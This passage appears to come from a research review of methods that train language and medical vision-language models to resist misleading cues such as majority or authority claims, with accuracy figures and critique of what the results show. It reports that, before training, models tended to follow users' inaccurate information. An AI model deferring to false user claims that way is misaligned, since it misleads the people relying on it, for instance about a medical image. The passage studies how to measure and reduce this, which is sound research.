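Training raised the model's accuracy for every type of cue, but also by 14.6 points on questions without a cue. Relative to the same model's accuracy without a cue, the loss from the majority claim grew from 2.9 points to 12.1, and the loss from the authority claim grew slightly. Only the loss from distraction shrank, from 20.3 points to 6.9. Much of the apparent carry-over could therefore be a general improvement at answering these questions.

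Wang and colleagues also report that the trained model changed its answer less often when they added misleading cues, including types it hadn't seen in training. This is better evidence of resistance, although a model that answers more consistently in general would do the same. On separate test questions from other subjects, accuracy with misleading cues rose from 70.1% to 83.3%.

They also compared training with debiasing prompts. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the prompts lowered accuracy under all three types of misleading cue and on clean questions, where it fell from 68.2% to 62.4%. In Qwen3-4B, clean accuracy fell to 40.9%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. This seems more likely to reflect a fault in how the model formatted its answers than misjudgement, so the 4B result is weak evidence about prompts.

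*Benchmarking and Mitigating the Impact of Noisy User Prompts in Medical VLMs* (Xue, Abbasi-Asl and Pedarsani, 2026) trains vision-language models to reason about a medical image and the user's claims, then reflect on both before answering, a method called cross-modal reflection. Before this training, models tended to follow the user's information whether or not it was accurate.

Xue and colleagues report considerably better resistance to inaccurate prompts both in-domain, on the kind of material used in training, and out-of-domain. The abstract gives no figures for either. It is also unclear from the abstract whether "out-of-domain" means new kinds of scan, new diagnostic tasks or new kinds of misleading prompt. Only the last would show that the training carries over to other biases.
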